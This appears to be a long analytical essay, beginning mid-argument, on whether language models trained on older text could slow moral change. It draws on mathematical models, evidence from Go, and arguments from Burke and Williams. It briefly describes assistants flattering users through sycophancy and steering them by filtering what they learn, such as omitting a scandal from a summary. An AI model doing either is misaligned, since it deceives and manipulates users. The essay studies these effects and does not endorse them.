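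No direct replication appears to have been published. The closest later study, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 chat sessions. Users soon settled into habits of expression and explored less than the open format allowed, and some of their wording shifted when a model's version changed. This makes an effect of version switches more believable. However, the study examined how people phrase requests, and early habits could narrow a user's messages without any retraining. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that WildChat's users differ from those of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and warns that results from WildChat may not hold for the average chatbot user.

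## Mathematical models of the slowdown

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* shows mathematically how too much mutual trust could stop a group from learning a fact that never changes. Moral norms do change, so a mathematical model of slower moral change must include something that changes over time, such as a norm spreading from person to person or conditions to which people gradually adapt their values. A language model that lags behind its users reduces the pace of change in the first case but only delays change in the second.

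### A norm that spreads from person to person

Suppose a share p of the population holds a new norm, which has an advantage s over the old one, as in the earlier equation for the spread of a minority norm. People get a share m of their moral learning from a language model and the rest from each other. The language model voices the new norm in a share q of its answers. After one round of learning, the share holding the norm is

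$$p' = (1-m)\,[\,p+s\,p(1-p)\,]+m\,q$$

This equation is only an illustration, and no published study has fitted it to data. Its parts are standard and come from two lessons in an online tutorial on cultural evolution. *Model 3* gives the rule in square brackets and treats s = 0.1 as a moderate advantage. *Model 7* covers migration, where newcomers replace a share m of each group at every step. Here the language model's answers take the place of the newcomers.

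While the norm is rare, it grows by a nearly constant percentage at each step. The table uses s = 0.10 and an invented value of m = 0.05:

| Language model | Early growth per step | Steps for a tenfold rise | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 24 | 100% |
| Voices the norm as often as people hold it | 9.5% | 25 | 100% |
| Closes a fifth of its gap to the public each step | about 8.1% | 30 | 100% |
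| Never voices the norm | 4.5% | 52 | about 47% |

Even a language model that reflects public opinion perfectly slows the norm's spread slightly (second row). It repeats the norm as often as people hold it, but without the persuasive advantage the norm has between people. This is a small version of Kenward and Sinclair's concern about machines replacing human influence.

In the third row, the language model keeps learning but is always somewhat behind. While the norm is rare, p and q both end up growing by the same factor g at each step, so

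$$g\,p = 1.045\,p+0.05\,q, \qquad g\,q = 0.2\,p+0.8\,q$$

where 1.045 is 0.95 × 1.10. The solution is g ≈ 1.081, with q at about 71% of p. This does more than delay the norm by a fixed amount, because each tenfold rise takes five or six steps longer than it would without a language model. A norm that starts with one person in 10,000 therefore loses about three times as much time on its way to 10% as one that starts with one person in 100. Every convert lost today would have gone on to convert others.

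The last row shows a language model that never learns the norm. Setting p′ equal to p, with q = 0, gives the level at which the norm stalls:

$$p^*=1-\frac{m}{(1-m)\,s}$$

This is about 47% when m is 0.05. If people got 10% of their moral learning from the same language model, the norm would shrink by 1% a step and disappear. Without the language model, everyone would have adopted it.

Conformity would make this worse. In the earlier example with D = 0.3 and s = 0.15, a norm took over if it started above 25% of the population. Adding a language model that never expresses the norm, with m = 0.05, raises that threshold to about 39%, and a norm that starts above it levels off at about 86% of the population.

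Biologists study a similar situation, in which an island population keeps receiving migrants from the mainland. *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations* finds that gene variants suited to the island become less common as migration increases. If many such variants are under selection together, their frequencies stay high until migration reaches a critical level and then collapse. This is only an analogy, but related moral norms might support each other in a similar way. If so, a language model could have little visible effect until people relied on it heavily.

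Real language models probably fall between the last two rows, because each one stays fixed while in use and its replacement is trained on newer text. They could also fall outside the table, because q could be higher than p if the people who write most are early supporters of a norm. If a language model's output expressed the norm twice as often as people held it, early growth would rise to 14.5%, which is faster than with no language model.

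### Values that follow changing conditions

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, take the other approach. Their mathematical model, developed at Google DeepMind, gives every user a personal assistant and tracks three things:

- V, the values the user holds now
- M, the assistant's picture of the user's values
- E, the values that would serve the user best under current conditions

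E moves when conditions change. For example, the arrangements that work best for looking after ageing parents change as people live longer and have fewer children. The simulations represent each set of values as 60 numbers and usually run for 10,000 steps with 1,000 users.

Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, the equations are

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt}=\lambda(V-M)$$

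Here α, the paper's "alignment strength", is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them. The learning rate w is how quickly the user adapts to conditions on their own, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. By default, α and λ are both 0.1 and w is 0.05, so at each step the user moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant's picture and a twentieth of the way towards the values that suit current conditions.

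In these equations, the anchor is the user's own past, while the worry about language models is usually about other people's old writing. But the same equations describe the population's average values if everyone shares one language model and M is that model's outlook, learned from the average user.

Now suppose conditions drift at a steady speed v. The user and the assistant eventually move at that speed too, each some distance behind. For the assistant to move at speed v, the second equation requires

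$$V-M=\frac{v}{\lambda}$$

Putting this into the first equation gives

$$v=-\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda}+w(E-V) \quad\Rightarrow\quad E-V=\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

At the default values, the assistant doubles the user's lag from 1/w = 20 steps' worth of drift to 0.2/0.005 = 40. The user lags by 20 steps even without an assistant (α = 0) because people take time to adapt. The assistant itself is 50 steps behind conditions.

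However, the assistant slows the change in users' values only while the lag is growing. Once the lag stops growing, their values move at speed v, as they would without the assistant. If everyone got an assistant on the same day, and each assistant started with an accurate picture of its user, the equations imply that the pace would fall to about two thirds of normal after 11 steps, then recover to 84% after 50 and 95% after 100.

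Tomašev and colleagues also prove that under steady drift, the total error, which combines the user's and the assistant's distances from current conditions, rises as α increases. Any fixed amount of influence therefore adds to this error in their model, so they propose influence that adapts to circumstances.

Users have little reason to notice the problem. The paper assumes that people rely on an assistant more when it matches their own values, with a probability of use equal to

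$$P=e^{-\gamma\,\lVert V-M\rVert^2}$$

where γ is 5 by default. The gap between user and assistant is v/λ whatever the value of α, so a more influential assistant does not seem any more out of date. With the default drift of 0.002 a step, that gap is 0.02 and the probability of use is 99.8%. The paper calls this a trust trap, because user and assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding part of the gap.

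### How long a step is

Because the steps have no calendar length, the extra 20 steps of lag could mean 20 weeks or 20 years. It is more informative to write the lag that the assistant adds as

$$\frac{\alpha}{w}\times\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The first factor is how strongly the assistant influences its users' views, compared with what they learn directly from the conditions around them. The second is how far the assistant lags behind its users, measured in time.

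The earlier rough estimate of the average age of a model's training text was 6.25 years. If a shared language model trails the public by that much and pulls a tenth as strongly as conditions do, it adds a lag of about seven and a half months. Support for same-sex marriage rose by about one percentage point in that much time, on average, between 1996 and 2022. The paper's defaults make the language model's pull twice as strong as that of conditions, which would add a lag of 12.5 years.

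A ratio of two seems far too high for contested issues such as abortion, which people rarely raise with assistants. It seems more plausible for everyday questions that someone asks an assistant several times a week and seldom discusses with anyone else.

### Institutions that follow opinion

So far, conditions have changed at a speed that people cannot affect. But laws, schools and employers are also part of people's conditions, and they partly follow opinion. Tomašev and colleagues add this with

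$$\frac{dE}{dt}=v+\kappa(\bar V-E)$$

where v is now the drift from outside causes, such as new technology, V̄ is the average user's values, and κ is how quickly institutions respond to opinion. Opinion trails conditions, so responsive institutions hold conditions back.

Let u be the speed at which everything eventually moves. The lag formula still applies, with u in place of v, so the gap between conditions and opinion is u(1 + α/λ)/w. Substituting it into the new equation gives

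$$u=v-\kappa\,\frac{u}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad u=\frac{v}{1+\dfrac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

With κ = 0.05 and the other parameters at their defaults, assistants permanently slow society from a half to a third of the speed of the outside drift, a reduction of one third. The paper calls this "double stagnation" because people and institutions slow each other down.

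This slowdown would be hard to see by comparing people with their institutions, because the gap between them is 10v without assistants and 13.3v with them, a fairly small difference. To detect it, a researcher would need to know how far society would have moved without assistants.

Institutions follow opinion in this way for some norms but not others. Courts and parliaments sometimes change the law before most people agree with the change, and the new law then influences opinion. The equation doesn't allow for this, because institutions in the equation never move ahead of the combined pull of outside drift and average opinion.

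### Developer values that stay fixed

A shared language model also has values that its developer chose. In an appendix, Tomašev and colleagues represent these as a fixed point C, which pulls on the assistant with strength c:

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=\lambda(V-M)+c\,(C-M)$$

They set dM/dt to zero, which makes the assistant's outlook a mixture of the user's values and the developer's. They conclude that central values "would not slow down" people's adaptation but would pull everyone towards C. This holds when conditions are constant. If conditions keep changing, users' values and the assistant's outlook keep changing too, so dM/dt can't be zero.

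The paper does not work out the case of steady drift, but its equations give the answer. Suppose conditions move at speed v, users at speed a and the assistant at speed b, while C stays still. After a long time t, the distances between them are roughly their differences in speed multiplied by t. The assistant's speed can stay constant only if the growing parts of its two pulls cancel out:

$$\lambda(a-b)-c\,b=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+c}\,a$$

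The same has to be true of the two pulls on the user:

$$\alpha(b-a)+w(v-a)=0$$

Substituting for b gives

$$a=\frac{w}{w+\alpha'}\,v, \qquad \alpha'=\frac{\alpha\,c}{\lambda+c}$$

The developer's values now reduce the pace permanently. With α, λ and w at their defaults, the pace depends on c as follows:

| Pull of the developer's values (c) | Users' pace compared with conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
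| 0.01 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| Very strong | 33% |

When c is 0.1, users move 50 units for every 100 that conditions move, so the gap between them keeps growing instead of levelling off at 40 steps. A pull a tenth as strong still reduces users' pace by 15%.

The long-run pace doesn't depend on where C is. Developers with unusually progressive values would pull people forward at first, but if those values never changed, they would slow all later movement as much as old-fashioned values would. The equation for edited social media posts gave a similar result. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI in that equation to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes their mind.

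Developers revise their values, and if C moves at the same average speed as conditions, the long-run pace returns to v and only a lag remains. With c = 0.1 and the other defaults, users trail conditions by 25 steps if developer values trail by 20, and by 15 steps if developer values are fully up to date. On their own, users would trail by 20 steps. The pace therefore stays slower only if developers leave their values unchanged for as long as the drift continues.

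People might also stop using an assistant whose values had become strange to them. With fixed developer values, c = 0.1 and the default drift, the gap between user and assistant would reach about 0.5 after 1,000 steps, which in the paper's formula gives a probability of use of about 29%. But the paper's equations for values keep α constant however much people use the assistant, so the pull never weakens. Allowing it to weaken would limit the slowdown, unless every available assistant had the same fixed values.

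Fixed values also make people more alike. Suppose two groups have no contact with each other and live under different conditions, which favour values of +1 and −1. If the developer's values are neutral and c is 0.1, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them.

### Sudden changes

Conditions can also change abruptly, as in a war or an ecological crisis. Tomašev and colleagues simulated this by moving E 0.8 units in a random direction, then counted the steps until people were doing 90% as well as before. Recovery took longer when assistants had more influence, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. Faster updating shortened recovery considerably.

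In a more extreme test, they moved E by 1.5 units and compared populations with α at 0.1 and 0.5. The first recovered quickly, while they describe the second as trapped in a persistent state of poor adaptation, still relying heavily on its assistants. The simulation ran for only 120 steps after the shock. With the other values at their defaults, the equations imply the following:

| Influence of the assistant (α) | Steps to close half the gap | Gap left after 120 steps |
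|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | less than 1% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 37% |

The strongly influenced population recovers slowly but is still moving. The paper proves that any disturbance dies away in the basic equations, as long as α, λ and w are positive. The "value lock-in" it describes is therefore much weaker than the near-permanent kind defined in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Slow recovery could still do great harm if a second crisis arrived before people had adapted to the first.

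### Filtered information and shared training text

An assistant can also slow adaptation by controlling what people learn about the world. Let φ be the share of a user's information about conditions that reflects the assistant's outlook instead. The assistant's effective pull rises to α + φw, and the user's effective learning rate falls to w(1 − φ). If half of the information is filtered in this way, the default lag grows from 40 steps to

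$$\frac{0.125+0.1}{0.1\times 0.025}=90$$

The lag grows without limit as φ approaches 1, because at φ = 1 the user learns nothing directly. This part of the mathematical model may matter more than direct persuasion. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a debate about care homes might never notice that it left out a recent scandal, and so would have no reason to resist the assistant's influence.

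In another extension, assistants learn from text that other assistants wrote, which the paper models as a pull between their outlooks. In its simulation, two people have no contact with each other, but their assistants' outlooks converge, and each assistant's outlook stays some distance from its user's.

If the assistants influence each other equally, these pulls cancel out in the average. In these equations, recycled text therefore reduces variety, but the average assistant, and so the average user, moves exactly as before. The earlier examples of model collapse gave a different result because each generation also exaggerated the majority view, an effect that the DeepMind equations do not include.

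### When fewer people find things out for themselves

The learning rate w is fixed in all of these equations, but in practice people who can easily get advice may put less effort into working things out. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates this with 1,000 agents in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Agents can try to discover the best behaviour themselves, which carries a small penalty and works about 63% of the time. They can also copy another agent, or an AI system that reflects the population's average behaviour, with no penalty.

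Agents whose behaviour suits the world are more likely to survive, and new agents inherit the survivors' way of learning. At first, copying does well because it takes no effort. As it spreads, fewer agents notice when the world has changed, and more of the copied behaviour is out of date. In the end, about 58% of agents behave in the way that suits the world, the same share as when nobody can copy. Alan Rogers found this paradox for copying between people in 1988, and adding an AI system that knows the whole population's behaviour did not remove it.

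Collins and colleagues also varied how often the AI system updated. Rare updates left fewer agents with the right behaviour, and the loss was larger when the world changed faster. Beyond a certain rate, more frequent updates made almost no difference. If the same applies to moral norms, releasing language models more often could help only up to a point.

In the DeepMind equations, lost effort would lower w, which represents people's own learning. If w fell from 0.05 to 0.04, the default lag would grow from 40 steps to 50, even if the assistant's influence stayed the same. Over several decades, this could matter more than any particular opinion in the assistant's answers.

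A population can also lose the variety that new practices come from. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts a mathematical model by Joseph Henrich in which each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most people do slightly worse than the person they copy, but a few happen to do better, and the next generation copies them. Improvement therefore depends on both how widely the results vary and how accurate the average copy is.

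In one model, some people use AI for suggestions and others have it do most of the work. Suggestions reduced the typical copying error by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, while having AI do the work reduced both by 50%. The group that had AI do the work was ahead at first because its average member made smaller mistakes, but the group that used suggestions overtook it after 18 generations. Halving both the error and the spread also halves the amount by which the best person in each generation is expected to surpass the last. But when individuals could choose, they moved towards letting AI do the work because it gave each of them better results immediately.

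Zhong and colleagues described skills, such as writing, where a better result is easy to recognise and copy. New moral norms also begin with a few people who act differently from everyone around them. But people often disagree about whether the new behaviour is an improvement, so most won't copy it simply because it exists. The result therefore gives reason to worry that the range of moral views could narrow, but it doesn't estimate how much more slowly norms would change.

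### What the equations leave out

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people's values may not change in the smooth, linear way they assume. In their equations, the further an assistant's values are from the user's, the harder it pulls the user's values toward its own. But a real user might reject an assistant with very different values, or react by moving away from it. They also assume that everyone has an assistant and that all assistants and users have the same α, λ and w. If half the population rarely used an assistant, those people would still adapt at the normal speed and influence the rest.

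Nobody is born or dies in the simulations, so the authors consider them reasonable only for periods shorter than a generation. This is a serious limitation, because a large part of moral change can come from younger generations replacing older ones. New generations would also weaken a purely personal anchor, because an assistant has no decades-old record of a sixteen-year-old's values. A shared language model could still pass older values on to the young, but estimating how much would require adding separate generations to the equations.

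In the paper's model, friends and campaigners also matter much less than they seem to have in real cases. The paper proves that when everyone faces the same conditions, social influence does not change the population's average values, because a conversation that raises one person's value lowers another's by the same amount. This leaves out persuasion by people with a better argument and the effect of learning that a friend is gay. The person-to-person equation has the opposite weakness, because its norm spreads only by contact. The norm's advantage, s, is also constant, so the equation cannot explain a reversal like the recent one on same-sex marriage.

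The most important assumption is that people's values should move towards E. Tomašev and colleagues count any distance from E as a loss, but they acknowledge that conditions can also favour harmful values. If a government punished people for defending a persecuted minority, E would move towards keeping quiet. An assistant that held users to their earlier values would then protect them from that shift, but the lag would still be a failure to adapt under the equations.

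Nobody has measured α, λ or w for any moral issue. The experiment by Teng and colleagues suggests that α can be above zero, but their chatbot followed instructions to persuade, while α describes the pull of an assistant in ordinary use. The work by Tsirtsis and colleagues is better grounded in one respect, because they estimated the effect of editing from real social media posts and a language model's edited versions of them. They still had to choose values for how stubborn people are and how many use the tool.

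*Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) explains that a mathematical model that produces a pattern shows that its assumptions are enough to cause the pattern, not that they cause it in the real world. By that standard, the equations show that language models could slow moral change without anyone intending it. Estimating the size of the effect would require at least the ratio α/w for a particular issue, the language model's time lag behind its users, and a record of how often its developer's values change.

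## Arguments that the effect would be small, reversed or welcome

The equations show how language models could slow moral change, but someone could accept all of them and still not worry. People have lived with much older texts for centuries, models may also push norms forward, and slower change might sometimes do good.

### Old books and new norms

People learned right and wrong from old text long before language models existed. Scripture and law codes are often centuries older than their readers, and norms changed anyway. By the rough estimate given earlier, the text used to train a model in use is only about six years old on average.

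A model's effect therefore depends on what people would have consulted instead. Suppose someone takes a tenth of their moral guidance from books that are 40 years old on average, and the rest from friends with up-to-date views. The average age of their guidance is 4 years. If a model whose guidance is about 6 years old replaces the books, the average falls to about 0.6 years. If the person keeps the books and the model replaces a tenth of the total guidance that came from friends, the average rises to about 4.6 years.

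A medium full of old text can also speed up change. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. Cosma Shalizi, a co-author, explains in a post (CRS, 2025) that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass between minds. Eighteenth-century presses reprinted many old books, but better printing also spread new ideas quickly, and Farrell and colleagues credit it with an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.

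The comparison with print is less reassuring than it looks. A printer could sell a new pamphlet within days, while a model learns about new writing only when its developer next trains it, unless it happens to find the text in a web search. Readers also had many separate sources. Suppose one source in ten mentions a new moral argument. Someone who consults 20 unrelated sources has a chance of

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

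of coming across it. Someone who asks a single model 20 times has a chance of only 10%, if that model either always mentions the argument or never does. Real models vary their answers and many people use more than one, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. A book also couldn't answer questions. The reader of a Victorian marriage manual had to work out how it applied to their own marriage, and might decide that it didn't. A model gives advice that already fits the details.

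Farrell and colleagues point out that editors, peer review and libel laws helped to limit the harms of print, and that people had to work for these protections over a long time.

A better reason to expect a small effect is that developers replace models often. If each new model reflects more recent values than the last, the lag behind society's values doesn't keep growing.

### What AI did to the game of Go

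Models might speed up moral change by adding ideas that people would not have had. A review by Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, draws on an argument by Levin Brinkmann and others that machines now affect all three parts of cultural evolution by producing new variants, passing them on, and influencing which ones people choose.

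The best-documented example is the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move, Move 37. Guilbeault and colleagues report that the move came from games the program had played against itself, and that it led to newer and better play by humans. They cite a study by Minkyu Shin and others, which found a marked rise in new opening moves between 2018 and 2021.

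But players also copied the AI. *PGD* (2022), a large collection of professional games, shows that professionals' moves matched the AI's top-rated moves much more often after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves of a game.

Novelty and copying can easily rise together. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes novelty (how far a work departs from earlier ones) from diversity (how much the works in a group differ from each other). If every professional player adopts the same surprising opening, this year's games differ from last year's but resemble each other. The paper also describes a brainstorming study in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea from people working without AI was unique, while 94% of the ideas people developed with ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine participants independently named their toy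 "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Moral change requires both new positions to choose from and enough people who hold different positions for long enough that others can see how they work out.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured diversity over a much longer period, using 118,348 games that people played between 1600 and 2024. The study concentrated on the first two moves and calculated the effective number of openings in use:

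$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of games that begin with opening i. Two equally popular openings give D = 2. If one of them accounts for 90% of games, D is about 1.4, because the other adds little variety. Players across the whole collection used 256 different openings, but the effective number was 11.1.

After AlphaGo, the diversity of openings rose moderately. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change then fell back to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Young professionals had changed the game far more in the early 1930s. Since the Second World War, diversity has been highest in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now and they formed many small communities. It fell as these gave way to a few large ones, well before AlphaGo. This supports the point about print, since the number of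 separate communities seems to have mattered more for variety than AlphaGo did. Youngblood and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who blames AI for convergence has to separate the effect of the model from that of the networks through which it reaches people.

Less encouragingly, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the range of openings across an online chess platform narrowed as players used more AI analysis. The study compared days just before and after changes to the AI feature with days around unrelated changes, which makes it more likely that the AI analysis caused the narrowing.

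Some of the change in Go has also lasted. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) found that professionals now sustain positions in which different parts of the board depend more strongly on each other, closer to those in games between AI programs. The evidence from games suggests that AI can change what experts do, but it doesn't show a lasting increase in variety.

### Why morals are different

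A Go player who doubts a new move can try it and see who wins. Later programs could even learn the game without human examples, because the rules determine the winner of every practice game. Developers have no equivalent test for moral views. Post-training rewards answers that fit present-day raters' preferences and written principles, so if a model produced a new moral position, further training would probably remove it. Even in Go, the test leaves out some of what people care about. Beheim notes that AI advisers are optimized only for winning, so their advice doesn't account for elegance or excitement.

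In laboratory experiments, people have kept some ideas that came from machines and dropped others. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes an experiment from 2022 in which people copied an AI's better but unintuitive solutions, but later learners did not keep using them. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compared 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players, and found a lasting effect. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. The machines used a strategy that only about one person in 600 discovered alone, and it survived through four later, all-human generations. The study concludes that machines can change a culture permanently if they find something that people rarely discover but can easily learn and teach.

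Some moral ideas fit that description. The idea that a slave's suffering counts as much as an owner's is easy to teach, yet whole societies failed to act on it. But strategies in a problem-solving task have scores, which give learners a good reason to keep the better one, whereas people who hear a new moral idea often have no agreed way to tell whether it is an improvement.

The comparison works better for the factual side of moral change. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) describes a society that believes it is wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily. To act on this belief, it might have to discover that dolphins are self-aware, that certain fishing nets kill them, and that there is another way to feed people. AI that helps scientists make such discoveries could speed up moral change without any new moral principle. But Guilbeault and colleagues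 cite research in which AI sped up work on established scientific questions while narrowing what scientists explored. Bekkerman's team, however, found in its large study of scientific papers that the range of topics had mostly followed earlier trends.

### Arguments, allies and upheaval

Models could speed up moral change without inventing new arguments, by passing existing ones between groups that rarely talk to each other. The surveys of moral arguments suggest that a position with better arguments about harm and fairness gains ground when more people hear them. Farrell and colleagues propose going further by having models that represent different perspectives debate each other, which might produce positions that combine several of those perspectives.

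Training on old text may hinder moral change less than it seems, because people often apply old principles to new questions. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a study by Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans in which GPT-3, trained on text from before COVID-19, successfully predicted what Republicans and Democrats would argue about vaccine mandates. But both parties already existed, and their attitudes to government were well documented. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite evidence that ideas ahead of their time often come from people on the margins of a culture. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be least accurate about whatever is rare in their training text or entirely new, and moral positions are usually both when they first appear.

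A model or a social media feed can also make a minority view look more popular than it is. Youngblood and colleagues point out that people who copy the majority respond to how common a view appears to be. In the earlier example with D = 0.3 and s = 0.15, a norm shrank if fewer than 25% of people held it. If 20% hold the norm but it looks like 30%, the pull of the majority falls from 0.18 to 0.12, which is less than the norm's advantage of 0.15, so the norm starts to grow. The same mechanism would equally help a harmful norm, or an old one that was dying out.

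People whose families or communities punish dissent might benefit most from talking privately with a model. A teenager in a strict religious town can ask it whether leaving the faith is wrong, and could form a view years earlier as a result. It is less clear whether this would change the town. If the conversation encourages the teenager to speak to a friend, the friend may admit to the same doubts. If it relieves the need to talk to anyone else, neither will learn of the other's doubts, and other residents will go on believing that everyone agrees. Much of the change on same-sex marriage seems to have depended on people coming out to those around them, which a chatbot can't do for them.

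AI could also speed up moral change by altering the conditions people live in. If machines take over much of the paid work, for example, people may have to rethink whether adults have a duty to work. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that relationships with AI are already producing new vocabularies for intimacy and may change what people expect from each other. They conclude from their review that culture is changing faster than before, but they did not measure the rate.

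Models could hold people back even while change of this kind speeds up. In the DeepMind equations, suppose AI doubles the speed at which conditions drift, while developers' fixed values halve the pace at which people adapt to those conditions. People's values would then change exactly as fast as they would have without AI, but fall further behind conditions every year. A survey that measured only the speed of moral change would not show this widening gap.

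### The case for a brake

Some moral change is for the worse, and anything that slows all change will slow that too. The classic defence of inertia comes from Edmund Burke, the Anglo-Irish politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790. Burke thought that any one person's stock of reason is small, and that customs hold what many generations have learned by trial and error, including lessons nobody can now explain. Reformers who discard a custom because they see no reason for it may discover its purpose only after it has gone. Burke accepted some reform, because he thought a state with no means of changing cannot preserve itself. The argument favours small, reversible changes.

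A language model is a rather odd way to preserve this inherited wisdom. Burke valued practices that had survived long use, whereas a model learns from whatever people wrote down, including recent forum posts, and then from raters' preferences.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when life is fairly safe, and to withdraw it when they believe that outsiders threaten them with violence, disease or competition for scarce resources. Politicians can cause this withdrawal by exaggerating a threat. On this account, gains such as equal rights for minorities are fragile, and a language model trained on text from calmer times could steady people during a panic.

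The DeepMind equations give some support to this idea. Suppose a scare shifts conditions by one unit for ten steps and then ends. By the end of the scare, people's values have moved 0.39 units without an assistant and 0.29 with one at the default settings. If parliament would repeal a minority's rights once values had moved 0.35 units, the assistant would have prevented the repeal.

People also take longer to recover with an assistant. Forty steps after the scare, their values are still 0.07 units from where they started, compared with 0.05 without one. In fact, adding up the equations over the whole episode gives

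$$\int V\,dt=\int E\,dt$$

where both are measured from their starting points. The total departure from people's original values is therefore the same with or without an assistant. The assistant spreads it over a longer time, with a lower peak.

An anchor to past values could resist bad changes more than good ones if bad changes tend to come in short bursts and good ones build steadily. Buchanan and Powell's account makes this plausible for panics about outsiders. But reforms also depend on short bursts of feeling, such as public anger after a factory fire, and the anchor would weaken those bursts too. Some moral decline is also slow. And if developers trained a model during a panic, it could keep the panic's values in circulation after people had calmed down.

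### The cost of waiting

Williams argues that every society, including the present one, is probably committing moral catastrophes without knowing it. A moral catastrophe is a grave wrong that affects very many victims and involves much of society.

The present generation is very unlikely to be the first to have got everything right morally. Almost every past society had practices that later generations found appalling, and most of the people involved thought they were behaving well. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

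The other reason is that there are so many ways to be wrong. A society may be mistaken about animals, prisons, abortion, foreign poverty, or something that nobody has thought to question. Suppose someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent issues, that current practice is not catastrophic. The probability that none of them is catastrophic is

$$0.95^{15}\approx 46\%$$

so at least one catastrophe is more likely than not. Williams considers this figure conservative, partly because many possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance of a catastrophe would be 15 × 5% = 75%. But the errors could also be related in the opposite way. If someone's confidence on every issue rests on the same general approach to ethics, the judgements may largely stand or fall together, and the chance of at least one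 mistake could be not much more than 5%. The historical argument doesn't depend on this calculation, although Williams admits to not being a historian and offers it largely as an impression.

If Williams is right, even a short delay is expensive. The examples in the article involve wrongs on the scale of a million victims a year. The earlier illustration of a shared model that pulls a tenth as strongly as conditions do gave an added lag of seven and a half months. Ending such a wrong that much later would mean about 625,000 more victims. An equal delay to a new wrong of the same size would spare as many people, so the balance depends on which kind of change is more common and how much is at stake. Let p be the share of moral changes that are improvements, G the average good they do, and H the average harm done by the rest. Slowing all change equally is beneficial only if

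$$(1-p)\,H>p\,G$$

If 60% of changes are improvements, the bad ones have to do more than one and a half times as much harm, on average, as the good ones do good for the changes to be harmful overall.

Williams argues that a society that changed its practices before understanding what was wrong with them would be as likely to make things worse as better. Williams recommends faster intellectual progress, so that people can recognise their mistakes, and a flexible society that can correct them quickly. One suggestion is sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it decide to renew it. An example of the inflexibility to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent the Civil War. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government could not have abolished slavery, and later amendments could not have changed this.

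Burke and Williams both want societies to be able to undo their mistakes, but they differ on whether existing practice deserves the benefit of the doubt. This suggests judging a language model's effect on inquiry separately from its effect on norms. A model could make people slower to abandon a custom while helping them find out sooner whom the custom harms. A model that left those victims out of its answers would be harder to defend on either view.

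### Facts and values

Whether the effect is small or reversed is mostly a factual question. Researchers could find out whether people consult models instead of friends or instead of old books, whether models bring minority arguments to new audiences, and whether users' views swing less during a panic. They could also check how often past reversals were brief.

Whether slower change is welcome is also partly a factual question, but a historian estimating p would need a standard for deciding which changes were improvements. Someone who thinks abortion is murder and someone who thinks it is a basic right would disagree about which changes of the last sixty years were improvements, even if they agreed about every event. Williams also assumes that there are moral facts that a society can get wrong. A reader who rejects that assumption can still regret past cruelty, but has less reason to expect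 that present practices contain undiscovered wrongs.

People who share a standard can still disagree about risk. Some would accept a longer wait for reform in return for more secure rights, while others, especially those waiting for the reform, would not. People can also disagree about who should be allowed to slow moral change. Someone who supports same-sex marriage might be glad if a popular assistant had softened the fall in support since 2023, and still object to a company's product having that much influence over a country's moral views.

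## Ways to keep models from holding norms in place

Developers could change the text a model learns from, how it picks up changes in people's values, how strongly it influences users, or who decides what it should say. Few of these remedies have been tested on real moral change, and most could cause some harm themselves.

### Newer text, with dates on it

Releasing models more often would barely reduce the age of their training text, as the earlier rough calculation showed. Giving recent text more weight would reduce it more. If the developer in that example halved a document's weight for every three and a half years of its age, the average age of the text while the model is in use would fall from 6.25 years to about 3.75.

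Giving recent text more weight in training has a drawback, because recent text contains more model-written material and reflects passing moods more strongly. A developer who did this during a panic about immigrants would build more of the panic into the model.

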